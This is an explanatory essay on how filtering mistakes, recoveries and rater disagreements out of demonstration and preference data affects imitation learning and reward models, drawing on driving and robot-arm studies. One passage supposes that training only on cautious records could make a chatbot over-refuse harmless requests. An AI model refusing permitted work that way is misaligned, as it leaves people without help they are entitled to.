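# What Is Lost When Human Mistakes Are Filtered Out of Demonstration and Preference Data

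## What gets filtered out of training data, and why

Learning from human data is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns behaviour from records of what people did or judged to be good, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers use these methods for tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. Most people can fold a towel, for example, but few could describe the joint angles involved. Household robots, driving software and chatbots all depend on such records for part of their training.

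Demonstration and preference data contain human mistakes and disagreements. A robot operator fumbles a cup and picks it up again, a driver brakes late, or a rater clicks the wrong button or disagrees with another rater. Developers usually filter out such material before training. They have good reasons to, but the material can also contain information. The operator who fumbles the cup also shows how to retrieve it, and raters may be split over an answer because it is more thorough than the alternative but harder to read.

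### Demonstrations, preference pairs and what a system learns from them

A demonstration is a recorded example of someone doing a task. For a robot, it includes camera images and joint positions, matched moment by moment with the commands an operator gave by remote control. For a language model, it is typically a request followed by a good answer. A preference pair is two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, with a judgment of which is better. Developers call the better output "chosen" and the other "rejected".

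*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides methods that learn from demonstrations into those that replicate the behaviour directly and those that infer the objective behind it.

Direct replication yields a policy, the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation. The standard technique is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, gives the usual objective, which is to adjust the policy π to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recorded data. Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction in words and a is what the demonstrator did next. This objective treats whatever the demonstrator did as the right answer, whether the action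 was good or bad. Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model to reproduce selected example outputs, works in the same way.

Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambitious than cloning, since it tries to estimate what a person values from how they behave. Suppose a driver slows down near a school. A cloned policy learns to brake when the camera shows a similar street. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate how much time the driver will give up for a given reduction in risk, and that estimate could also guide the car on a street nobody recorded.

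Preference pairs lead to values by a shorter route. Developers fit a reward model, which scores outputs, to the human judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual form, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73% and a gap of three points about 95%. The formula is a case of noisy-rational choice, which models people as picking better options more often and erring less as the difference in value grows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Lambert notes that reward modelling is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Both address the same problem at a high level, but people often treat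 them as separate subjects because their implementation and focus differ so much.

### Three kinds of filter

Filtering by outcome keeps only the episodes that ended in success. Black and colleagues trained π0.5 first on a broad mixture of robot and web data, then in a shorter stage that specialised it for household work. The robot recordings for the shorter stage came from mobile robots, which had supplied about 400 hours of data from roughly 100 homes, and from fixed arms in other homes. The developers kept only successful episodes below a fixed length. The length limit can also remove successful episodes that contain mistakes, since an operator who drops a sponge, retrieves it and finishes the job may well exceed it.

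Developers of AI systems that repair software use the same kind of filter. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which a strong model attempts each repair several times and developers train a smaller model on the attempts that pass the project's tests. In one widely used pool, 65 to 70% of tasks contributed no training data because the strong model never produced a passing repair. The filter therefore removes the tasks that were hardest for that model, along with every partial success on them.

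Filtering by conduct means removing episodes or steps that look risky, clumsy or harmful, however they ended. This also removes near-misses, episodes that almost failed, which filtering by outcome would keep. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers at the Chinese retailer JD.com trained a model to control robots and smart toys. The demonstrations came from a model acting in a simulated environment, not from people. If the model broke a rule, for instance by skipping a required confirmation, the developers excluded the episode from supervised fine-tuning even when the model later corrected itself. They kept recoveries, the actions that lead from an error back to a familiar situation, only where valid actions had met a failure in the environment, such as a timeout. They used some of the rule-breaking episodes as the rejected half of preference pairs, so a reward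 model could learn that they were worse, but the policy never learned to imitate the corrections.

The robot company Figure made almost the same distinction when filtering human demonstrations. According to its *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, the company excluded slower, missed and failed attempts at sorting packages, but deliberately kept corrections made necessary by chance events rather than operator error. This distinction makes sense for judging the operator, but it is less obviously right for training the robot, which will make errors of its own and need to recover from problems whatever their cause.

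Filtering by agreement means removing judgments on which raters or models disagree, or keeping only the majority's answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built an open collection of over 40,000 preference pairs this way. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The developers kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, which they took as a sign that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. They then averaged the three scores and rounded the result. They published the pairs that came out at zero but did not train reward models on them.

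The rule can make raters look more unanimous than they were. If five raters give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the three closest are 2, 2 and 1, their rounded average is 2, and the final label is that the second response is better. The label doesn't reflect the two raters who clearly preferred the first response. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 the level expected by chance, and they attribute it partly to the removal of outliers. The collection is still in use, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists HelpSteer3 among the data for its RLHF stage.

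Agreement filters can remove ties as well as disagreements. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), on a model that ranks products in an online shop, had AI judges compare pairs of products, showing them each pair in both orders. A judge that switched products when the order changed counted as abstaining. A pair was kept only if at least one judge chose the same product both times and no other consistent judge chose the other product. The filter kept 10,511 of 23,000 pairs. Of the discarded pairs, 12,350 were ties on which every judge abstained, and only 139 were conflicts between judges. Many ties were to be expected because the paired products came from neighbouring places in an existing ranking, but the result is still a reason not to read every discarded judgment as a clash of values.

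### What people leave out before a developer sees the data

Much of the selection happens earlier. Writers delete their false starts, so the finished text is what reaches a training set. A robot operator who drops the object at the start of a take can stop the recording and begin again. Software repositories have the same gap. A published fix shows the state the code should reach, but *From Patches to Trajectories* points out that it does not describe a valid process of discovery. To use such fixes for training, the paper had to reconstruct the facts a programmer would have needed to find before writing the fix, and the order in which to find them.

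Skilled operators can also leave out steps that they don't need but the robot does. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes an experiment in which operators were asked to make a robot pick up a block outside its initial view, using the nearer hand. Some operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it. Policies trained on those efficient demonstrations chose the correct hand in 50 to 53% of trials, no better than guessing. In another condition, the operator first made the robot lean over and look. The resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials, and its success at the whole task rose to 60%, from 40% or less. The efficient recordings lacked this search because the operators had skipped it, not because anyone had deleted it.

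Companies also shape demonstrations through instruction. Figure worked with its operators to make their package handling more uniform and reports that this improved results significantly. Direct counts of the takes operators throw away or the errors writers delete are hard to find, so nobody can say how much of the total loss occurs at this stage.

### The case for filtering

Maniformer measured how closely a robot policy copies flaws in its demonstrations. It trained four versions of π0.5 to move blocks with two arms, each on 100 demonstrations, and replaced 0, 20, 50 or 80% of the clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. Such motions often come from the equipment: when the video lags, the operator overshoots, waits and moves back. Between the cleanest and the most contaminated set, the average wrist path grew by 0.215 metres in the demonstrations and by 0.194 metres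 in the trained robot, so the policy retained about 90% of the added distance. It smoothed out more than half of the added jerkiness, but the time to finish still rose by 29%, from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds. These percentages come from one task and one model and may not carry over to other robots, but other robots should still learn the detours, because behaviour cloning treats a detour as the correct action.

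The team recommends judging demonstrations on path length, continuity and duration as well as success, while keeping indirect movements that have a purpose, such as looking for an object or avoiding an obstacle. Path length alone cannot distinguish these from wasted movement, since the leaning and looking that rescued the hand-choice task would also add distance.

Errors can also be plain noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested preferences about how chatbots use memory and had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. When they had first called one answer "slightly better", they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 cases, or 58.6%. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" judgments. The sample is small, but a system that closely fits "slightly better" labels will partly be learning what people happened to click on a given day.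 Lambert lists it as an open question whether disagreement between raters is noise or signal. The question is also hard when raters disagree with themselves, as they did here, because they may have been careless or the two answers may have been about equally good.

Wrong labels do a different kind of damage by attaching a sound movement to the wrong instruction. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared two methods of detecting them. Removing the demonstrations flagged by the better method raised average success on a real robot from 73.8% to 78.8%, while removing those flagged by the other lowered it to 67.5%. These differences are suggestive at most, because each condition had only three training runs. But the paper gives a plausible reason for caution, which is that removing a demonstration also removes its examples of fine motor control,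 including the good ones. It also tested correcting the instruction and keeping the recording, which avoids that loss.

Finally, a smaller and cleaner set costs less to train on and can give better results. Figure reports 40% higher throughput from curated demonstrations, with a third less data. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because throughput measures speed and the curation removed slow demonstrations. The evidence from software repair is broader. With only 1,800 curated examples, *From Patches to Trajectories* raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 10.8 percentage points compared with training on every attempt that passed the tests, and cut the cost of running the system by about 15%. Passing the tests was too weak a standard because some successful attempts reread the same files or ran to the limit of 100 steps and happened to leave working code behind.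 This supports filtering by how an attempt was carried out as well as by its outcome, which means removing more data.

### What filtering might cost

Most of these results are averages of speed or success on tasks that resemble the training data. A policy can do well on such an average even if its training data has no example of what to do after knocking the cup over. Similarly, accuracy on clear preferences can be high when a reward model's data has little evidence about how people weigh brevity against completeness, since close pairs are often the ones that reveal this. So it is worth asking whether each kind of filter removes information about recovery and tradeoffs that the system cannot get from the remaining data.

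If it does, the error could make learned values too cautious or copied behaviour fragile, and which of these happens may depend on what the filter selects for. Records that contain only wide safety margins might lead a system to infer that people care more about safety, relative to speed or usefulness, than they do. In a chatbot, this excessive caution would show up as over-refusal, meaning that it refuses harmless requests. Copied behaviour might instead work smoothly while everything goes to plan but be unable to recover after the first slip.

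## Learning to steer: cars trained only on good driving

A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording of careful driving has almost no examples of how to return there after drifting away. This gap appears even when nobody filters the data. Researchers on self-driving cars have studied it since the late 1980s. Because they can measure a car's position in metres and count its collisions, driving is a good way to test how much the missing examples matter and whether developers can replace them with artificial ones.

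### ALVINN's shifted images

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images (*ALVINN*, 1989). The images took hours of computing to produce, and the network drove badly on curves sharper than the simulated ones. He then switched to a human teacher. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes the method. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the camera images, with the person's current steering direction as the right answer.

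This was behaviour cloning. Pomerleau saw that because the driver kept to the centre of the road, the network would never be trained on situations in which it had to recover. When it drove by itself, it would sometimes stray, and it would not have learned how to steer back.

Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of position. It then adjusted the driver's steering direction to correct for the shift. If the driver was going straight ahead, for example, an image showing the van a metre too far to the right was paired with steering to the left. After about five minutes of this training, the network could drive the same road, including parts it had not seen, at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau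 had also considered having the driver swerve on purpose but judged it impractical, as he explained in a later chapter, *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1993).

ALVINN's training also removed real human errors. The network learned from a rolling set of 200 images. Whenever 15 new ones arrived, the software discarded the ten on which the network's error was lowest and another five at random. Discarding low-error images kept long straight stretches from crowding out the curves. The random discards were meant to remove images recorded when the driver had steered wrongly. A network can't easily fit a wrong label, so its error on such an image stays high, and a rule that discarded only low-error images would keep it indefinitely.

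Deleting human errors is largely compatible with adding artificial ones. A cloned policy needs training examples of the situations that mistakes lead to, paired with good responses, but it gains nothing from copying the mistakes themselves. Shifted images provide such examples by pairing an unusual view of the road with the right steering direction. A driver's lapse instead adds an example in which an ordinary view is paired with the wrong direction.

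### Why small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave Pomerleau's worry a mathematical form. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad), and a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. Until its first error the policy stays in those situations, so the chance that the first error falls on any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case that error leads somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and every step from then on is bad. An error on the first step then costs T, an error on the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

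ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this figure. The published bound, T²ε, is about twice as large because its ε is an average over the steps, and the errors may occur mostly at the start, where they do the most damage.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations and let it act. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the training data, train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat the cycle. This way, the policy learns from its own mistakes and the expert's corrections.

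If ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself visits, and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then the total extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

The table works this out for a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1%.

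| What an error does | Expected bad steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Affects only the step on which it occurs | 1 |
| Costs at most five steps before recovery (u = 5) | at most 5 |
| Makes every later step bad until a second error cancels it | about 29 |
| Makes every later step bad, permanently | about 37 |
| General worst-case bound, T²ε | at most 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula for predicting sequences that Ross and colleagues quote, and the figure of 37 assumes an independent 1% chance of a first error at each step. The worst-case bound is useless at these values because no policy can have more than 100 bad steps in 100.

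DAgger's better guarantee depends on recovery being possible. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u is close to T and the advantage disappears. The method also needs an expert to label thousands of unusual situations and a policy flexible enough to match those labels. Its ε may be higher than on clean demonstrations because the situations are more varied.

Behaviour cloning does not always suffer quadratic growth in error, either. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the data it needs does not have to grow with the length of the task if the policy can match the expert and the total penalty for an episode is bounded. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) covers learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere, for instance because their sensors are worse. Such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes, and it must interact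 with its surroundings to find out which are serious.

The experiments by Ross and colleagues are consistent with this. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a policy cloned from a human player kept falling off, and more laps from the player did not help because they were too similar. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. On handwriting recognition, though, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A misread letter affects only a small part of the input for the next one, so errors are less likely to compound.

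### ChauffeurNet and synthetic collisions

DAgger is awkward to use with real cars because the learner has to make its mistakes on a road. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at Waymo, went back to creating artificial errors. They used about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving and far more data than Pomerleau had. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, with other vehicles shown as boxes, rather than camera images. This made it easy to move the car and redraw the scene.

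The researchers took stretches of expert driving, displaced the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the displaced point and back to the original destination. They discarded paths that curved too sharply to drive, but kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road, because the real data contained no collisions. They weighted each perturbed example a tenth as much as a real one so that the network would not learn to drive erratically.

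A path that leads to a collision is a bad example to imitate, so the team added penalties for overlapping with other objects or with anything off the road. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation objective for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some related objectives. They compared five versions in simulation, with 20 scenarios per test. All five could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights.

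The versions differed more on harder tests. When the car started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve, the version without perturbations recovered in none of the 20 scenarios. Adding perturbed examples let it recover in the half with lower starting speeds. Versions that combined perturbations, penalties and less weight on imitation recovered every time. When a parked car blocked part of the road, every version except the final one hit it about half the time. The final version hit it in 10% of scenarios, some of which may have left too little time for any driver to steer around it. Examples of error therefore helped most when training also penalised bad outcomes.

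The purely cloned driver hit the parked car in some scenarios and stopped behind it indefinitely in others. In two of the tests with a slow car ahead, the final version tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

Bansal and colleagues also found that an ordinary accuracy test ranked the models in the wrong order. On 10,000 recordings of expert driving, the purely cloned model predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final model did, although it drove much worse. Because the test used recordings, the cloned model never faced situations caused by its own driving. A developer who judged training data by this kind of score would conclude that the synthetic errors had made the model worse.

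### Perturbed scenes with substitute experts

Many newer driving systems work directly from camera images, so moving the car in a recorded scene requires a realistic picture of what its cameras would have recorded from the new position. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, rendered these pictures from three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets. Starting from 100,000 recorded scenes, they moved the car by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres along the road. They then tried two substitutes for a human expert to demonstrate the right response. The first searched the recorded human driving for a manoeuvre that would bring the car back to where the real driver had ended up. The second was a rule-based planning program with perfect knowledge of the scene, which searched for the best path from the car's new position. After filtering out unsuitable results, they had 147,000 scenes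 with the first kind of response and 237,000 with the second.

They tested three types of driving model on a benchmark of difficult scenes, scored from 0 to 100, with a zero for any serious violation such as a collision that is the car's fault. Adding perturbed scenes to the real data raised the score from 24.4 to 30.2 for a model that predicts a single path, from 27.5 to 32.6 for one that generates several, and from 41.9 to 48.0 for the larger version of one that ranks a fixed list of paths. Most of the benchmark's scenes are themselves rendered from reconstructions, which may favour models trained on rendered images. The gains were at most 2.9 points on a broader benchmark of real scenes.

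Training on the planning program's driving usually worked better than training on the human-like recoveries. Gains from the recoveries levelled off sooner, which Tian and colleagues attribute to their always leading back to the same recorded drive. Perturbed data may also correct excessive caution. With the extra data, the smaller version of the ranking model improved its score for progress along its route in the difficult real scenes from 57.4 to 75.7, but the larger version's score fell from 76.1 to 71.5.

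SimScale was stricter than ChauffeurNet about which errors were useful. It discarded displaced paths that crashed or left the road, and kept near-collisions from which the car could still recover. The models improved even though the synthetic mistakes had been filtered by conduct.

He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, both deleted and synthesised data, much as was done for ALVINN. They started with about 50 hours of data from remotely operated delivery robots on American pavements, removed abnormal stretches such as driving backwards, and smoothed out the operators' habits. They then generated artificial drifts, with matching camera views, in which the robot wanders off its path and returns. On a test set of perturbed scenes, this data cut the error in the predicted position one second ahead from 0.91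 to 0.65 metres. The error eight seconds ahead fell proportionally less, from 9.1 to 8.6 metres. Accuracy on ordinary driving also improved slightly.

In outdoor trials, the complete system reached its goal 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier model retrained on the same recordings. On the 400-metre route, it needed 4 human interventions, while the earlier model needed 11. The two systems also differed in design, so the trials don't show how much of the improvement came from the corrective data. Some of the backward driving that the team removed may have been operators getting a robot out of a bad position.

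### Examples near the boundary

Recovery is not the only thing missing from good driving. Many systems propose several paths and use a second model, a scorer, to pick one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, argue that expert drivers rarely approach the limit of a rule, and that a scorer needs examples from both sides of a limit to know where it lies. If every recorded car stays a metre from the kerb, the records fit a limit at 10 centimetres as well as one at 90. (What a system can infer about forbidden behaviour from safe behaviour alone is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

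The researchers built the missing examples by shifting the human driver's path in small steps, either sideways towards the edge of the road or forwards towards the vehicle in front. With the forward shifts, they aimed for one near-miss with a gap of half a metre and three collisions with overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre. They trained scorers for two existing planners with and without these paths.

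The argument is persuasive, but the measured benefit was small. Scores rose by 0.4 points for one planner and 0.3 for the other, to just above 90 on the same kind of 100-point scale as SimScale's. This may be because the planners' own proposals already included many failures. About 8% of one planner's proposals and 17% of the other's failed the collision test, so even the scorer without the designed examples had learned from some bad paths.

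### A policy that recovered anyway

In September 2026, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) reported that a policy trained only on good driving could recover from its own mistakes, which is evidence against the view that cloned drivers need examples of recovery. The policy learned from about 3.3 hours of driving by the built-in autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator. The demonstrations included no recovery routes, shifted images or corrections of the learner's mistakes. The trained policy still drove for hours without a collision, making 72,000 decisions an hour. Kieto saw it leave the lane or the road, steer back and carry on.

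This shows that the quadratic bound is a worst case rather than a forecast. It is weaker evidence that recovery data is unnecessary, because Kieto observed the recoveries without counting them and there was no other traffic. The policy also received a list of points along the centre of the nearest lane, calculated from the car's exact position, so its input always showed which way the lane was. A policy that drives from camera images has to find the lane itself.

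The demonstrations also contained small errors. To add variety, the software started each recording with the car up to 25 centimetres off-centre and up to 3 degrees off its heading, and the autopilot corrected this. Kieto suggests that these small corrections may have generalised to larger deviations, and proposes testing this by training policies with no offsets, with the small ones and with deliberate recovery routes, then starting each up to 3 metres out of position. Until somebody runs that test, the result is compatible with a weaker version of Pomerleau's view, that a policy needs some examples of returning to the lane but they can be small and accidental.

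### Can synthetic errors replace real ones?

Synthetic errors can largely replace human ones when a car has drifted out of position. A developer can use geometry to calculate both the error and its correction, and can cover every displacement evenly without endangering anyone. Real human errors have no special advantage here, because networks and drivers make different mistakes. A person may brake late because of a phone call, while a network may drift because of an unusual shadow. The best-matched errors are the learner's own, which is why DAgger collects those.

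Other people's behaviour is harder to synthesise. A recording of a real near-miss shows whether the other driver braked, swerved or failed to notice. Tian and colleagues simulated these reactions with a standard formula for how drivers follow one another. The ranking model learned slightly more from scenes with reacting traffic than from a larger number of scenes in which other vehicles ignored the car. The smaller version scored 44.4 points with reacting traffic and 43.7 without, and the larger version scored 46.7 and 45.6. So reactions matter, but the formula leaves out much of what happens when two drivers both hesitate at a junction. Bansal and colleagues likewise expected that highly interactive situations such as merging would need exploration in simulation.

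Synthetic corrections also contain little evidence of how people balance competing goals. A driver who has drifted towards a cyclist weighs the passengers' comfort against the cyclist's safety when choosing how sharply to steer away. For SimScale's planning program, engineers wrote the rules that set this balance. Its human-like alternative reused manoeuvres from people who were mostly driving normally rather than recovering from mistakes. A benchmark score based on fixed rules wouldn't reveal how these corrections differ from human ones, since the benchmark's designers chose which balance scores best.

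None of these studies compared a policy trained on real human recoveries with an otherwise identical one trained on synthetic recoveries. That comparison would show how much is lost. Real recoveries are easier to collect with robot arms than with cars, because an operator can take over after a mistake without endangering anyone.

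## Robot arms: failed attempts, recoveries and curated demonstrations

Operators can safely take over when a robot arm is going wrong, so researchers have collected many real recoveries. Other researchers have instead deleted weak demonstrations, including many successful ones. Both approaches have produced large gains, and they conflict less than they seem to because they mostly deal with different kinds of data.

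### Recoveries collected on purpose

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used open collection of robot-arm demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes and a correction in 16.58%. In their terms, a recovery returns the arm to a position that successful demonstrations pass through earlier in the task, while a correction moves it to a position from later in the task. Suppose a robot is putting a shirt on a hanger and the hanger snags on the collar. The operator makes a recovery by pulling the hanger out again, or a correction by working it in from where it is stuck.

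The Carnegie Mellon University researchers started from HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person watches the robot work and takes over when it has trouble. Without further guidance, operators who take over mostly continue the task. In a simulated test, they produced three to ten times as much correction as recovery.

Hu and colleagues therefore gave operators two rules. First, an operator who takes over must return the arm to a familiar position before completing the current step. Second, the episode ends after that step, even if later steps remain. Without the second rule, the robot would practise those later steps from positions that a person helped set up and that it might never reach alone. Stopping early also leaves operators more time for the first steps, on which the later ones depend.

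The researchers first collected full demonstrations and trained a policy on them. In each later round, the robot attempted the task, and operators took over with virtual-reality controllers when it seemed about to fail. The researchers then retrained the policy on all the data so far. A heat map on the operator's screen showed where the grippers had spent most of their time in the first demonstrations, so operators could see which positions counted as familiar.

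The training data included the full demonstrations, the operators' recoveries and corrections, and any attempts that the robot completed without help. It left out the steps that led the robot into trouble. RaC therefore filters data as well as collecting it. Without this filtering, behaviour cloning would teach the robot to snag the hanger as well as to free it.

The method was tested on three real two-armed tasks, which were hanging a shirt on a rack, snapping an airtight lid onto a container, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. It was also tested on a simulated two-armed task, fitting three parts together. With 5 hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 47 of 60 trials (78.3%). An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. Another, GR-3, reached about 64% with 116 hours, although its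 robot also had to turn and carry the shirt to the rack.

The paper's claim that RaC needs a tenth of the data is based on these comparisons, but they involve different robots and models, so the savings can't all be attributed to recoveries. The researchers' own comparison on shirt-hanging is more informative. They trained the same kind of policy on full demonstrations alone, and RaC matched its performance with at most half as much data. They lacked the resources to repeat this on the other real tasks. RaC also did better than HG-DAgger with the same amount of human data.

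### Why undoing progress can help

A recovery makes the task longer and, taken by itself, moves it backwards. It helps because it allows another attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided that recovery always works and the attempts are independent. At 50% per attempt, this gives 75% after two attempts and 87.5% after three. The benefit is larger for a task with several steps. A robot that has to get through five steps in a row at 50% each will finish about 3% of the time. With three attempts at each step it will finish about 51% of the time.

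Both assumptions are optimistic. If the arm gets back to a good position only 80% of the time, the chance of success within three attempts falls from 87.5% to 78%, and even with unlimited attempts it would not exceed 83%. Attempts are also rarely independent. If a shadow makes the robot misjudge where the collar is, the robot will probably misjudge it again from the same position.

Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is nonetheless the easier skill to learn. The robot can start again from almost any position with the shirt on the table and the hanger above it, but only a narrow range of movements gets the hanger into the collar. Because recovery can be imprecise, it should take fewer examples to teach.

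Some of their measurements fit this account. In simulation, RaC policies had longer successful runs than the alternatives, as one would expect if the robot was retrying. Policies trained only on full demonstrations had the shortest successful runs, probably because they succeeded only when nothing went wrong. In one exception, the arms pressed with excessive force until the part went in.

The researchers also found that success rose roughly in line with the average number of recoveries in a policy's successful runs. But the policies with more recoveries came from later rounds and had more training data of every kind, which could also explain their success. Recoveries don't account for all of the advantage over HG-DAgger either. In simulation, ending the episode after each intervention improved results even when operators intervened in the same way.

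### Broad data first, polished data later

Recoveries can also come from a large, untidy collection of demonstrations that nobody gathered to show them. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe training the predecessor of the π0.5 model in two stages. The first stage used over 10,000 hours of robot data, covering 68 tasks on seven types of robot, along with open collections such as DROID. The second used demonstrations of one task, selected to show a consistent and fluent way of doing it. The simplest tasks needed about 5 hours of these demonstrations, and the most complex needed 100 hours or more.

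Like Pomerleau, the researchers expected that a model trained only on good demonstrations would not learn how to recover. A model trained only on the broad data would have examples of recovery but would not learn to work efficiently. A model trained on both should imitate the polished demonstrations when it can and fall back on the earlier, broader data when something goes wrong. If recoveries were as common in the 10,000 hours as in the DROID sample, the small share of episodes containing one would still amount to several hundred hours.

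Black and colleagues present this as an intuition, and their experiments do not test it. The model trained in both stages often did better than one trained only on the final task, sometimes by a factor of two. But the broad first-stage data also contained more objects, rooms and kinds of movement, any of which could explain the gain. A direct test would delete the recoveries from that data and change nothing else.

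### Failures with a label

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, later used the kind of failing steps that RaC discards. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, let robots practise, kept the failed attempts, and marked each stretch of action as good or bad before training on it.

The marking depends on a second model that estimates how many time steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that end in failure. Suppose it estimates 500 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 400. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions get an advantage of +50. If the robot drops the shirt instead and the estimate rises to 600, the advantage is 500 − 600 − 50 = −150. Actions with an advantage above a threshold are labelled "Advantage: positive", and the rest are labelled "Advantage: negative". The policy receives the label as an extra input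 and learns to predict both kinds of action. When the robot is in use, the developers supply the positive label to prompt the kind of action that had that label in training.

The researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive for most tasks, and about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow. Most of the practice data was therefore labelled negative, and a filter with the same threshold would have deleted it.

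Operators stepped in during some of the robot's practice, and their actions always received the positive label. This assumes that experts correct mistakes well. The paper acknowledges that taking over mid-task is disruptive and that the quality of corrections varies, so it uses corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own practice to improve speed and finer points.

Practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour when making espresso or folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. In another test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

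These gains come from the additional practice as well as from the labels. To separate the two, Amin and colleagues trained other policies on the same practice data by different methods. One of these, advantage-weighted regression, gives low-scoring actions little or no weight, so it works much like a filter. On T-shirts and shorts, it achieved a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy than training with labels did. This is the closest thing here to a direct comparison between labelling bad actions and deleting them, and labelling did better. However, the comparison covers only one of the easier tasks, and the regression policy started from a model that had not been trained with labels.

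### Successful demonstrations that did harm

The evidence for deletion is just as strong, and it also shows that a demonstration can be harmful even if the operator made no mistake. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, used only successful demonstrations. Their method, Demo-SCORE, first trains a policy on all of them and has the robot attempt the task at several points during training. A small classifier then learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones by the robot's positions. Finally, the method discards the demonstrations that look more like the failures and trains a new policy on the rest.

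Training on the selected demonstrations instead of all of them raised success rates in simulation by 15 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the task. On four tasks with real robots, success rose by 15 to 40 points. On a fifth, filling a cup with jelly beans, the policy trained on all the demonstrations never finished the whole task, while the policy trained on the selected ones finished it 20% of the time.

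The rejected demonstrations often used a technique that suited the operator but not the robot. When the task was to pick up a strawberry, the method tended to discard approaches from above and keep approaches from the side. In a task with a marker pen, it discarded demonstrations that gripped the edge of the cap. A person reviewing the recordings would have had little reason to reject either technique.

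Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on all the demonstrations and all the robot's attempts, each labelled as a success or failure. On a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, this policy succeeded 87.1% of the time, against 79.9% for training on the unlabelled demonstrations and 94.4% for Demo-SCORE. Labelling probably did less well than Demo-SCORE because every demonstration had succeeded, so the unreliable techniques received the same label as the reliable ones. This seems to contradict the π*0.6 result, but Amin and colleagues labelled short stretches of action by their effect, which can pick out a poor grasp inside a successful episode.

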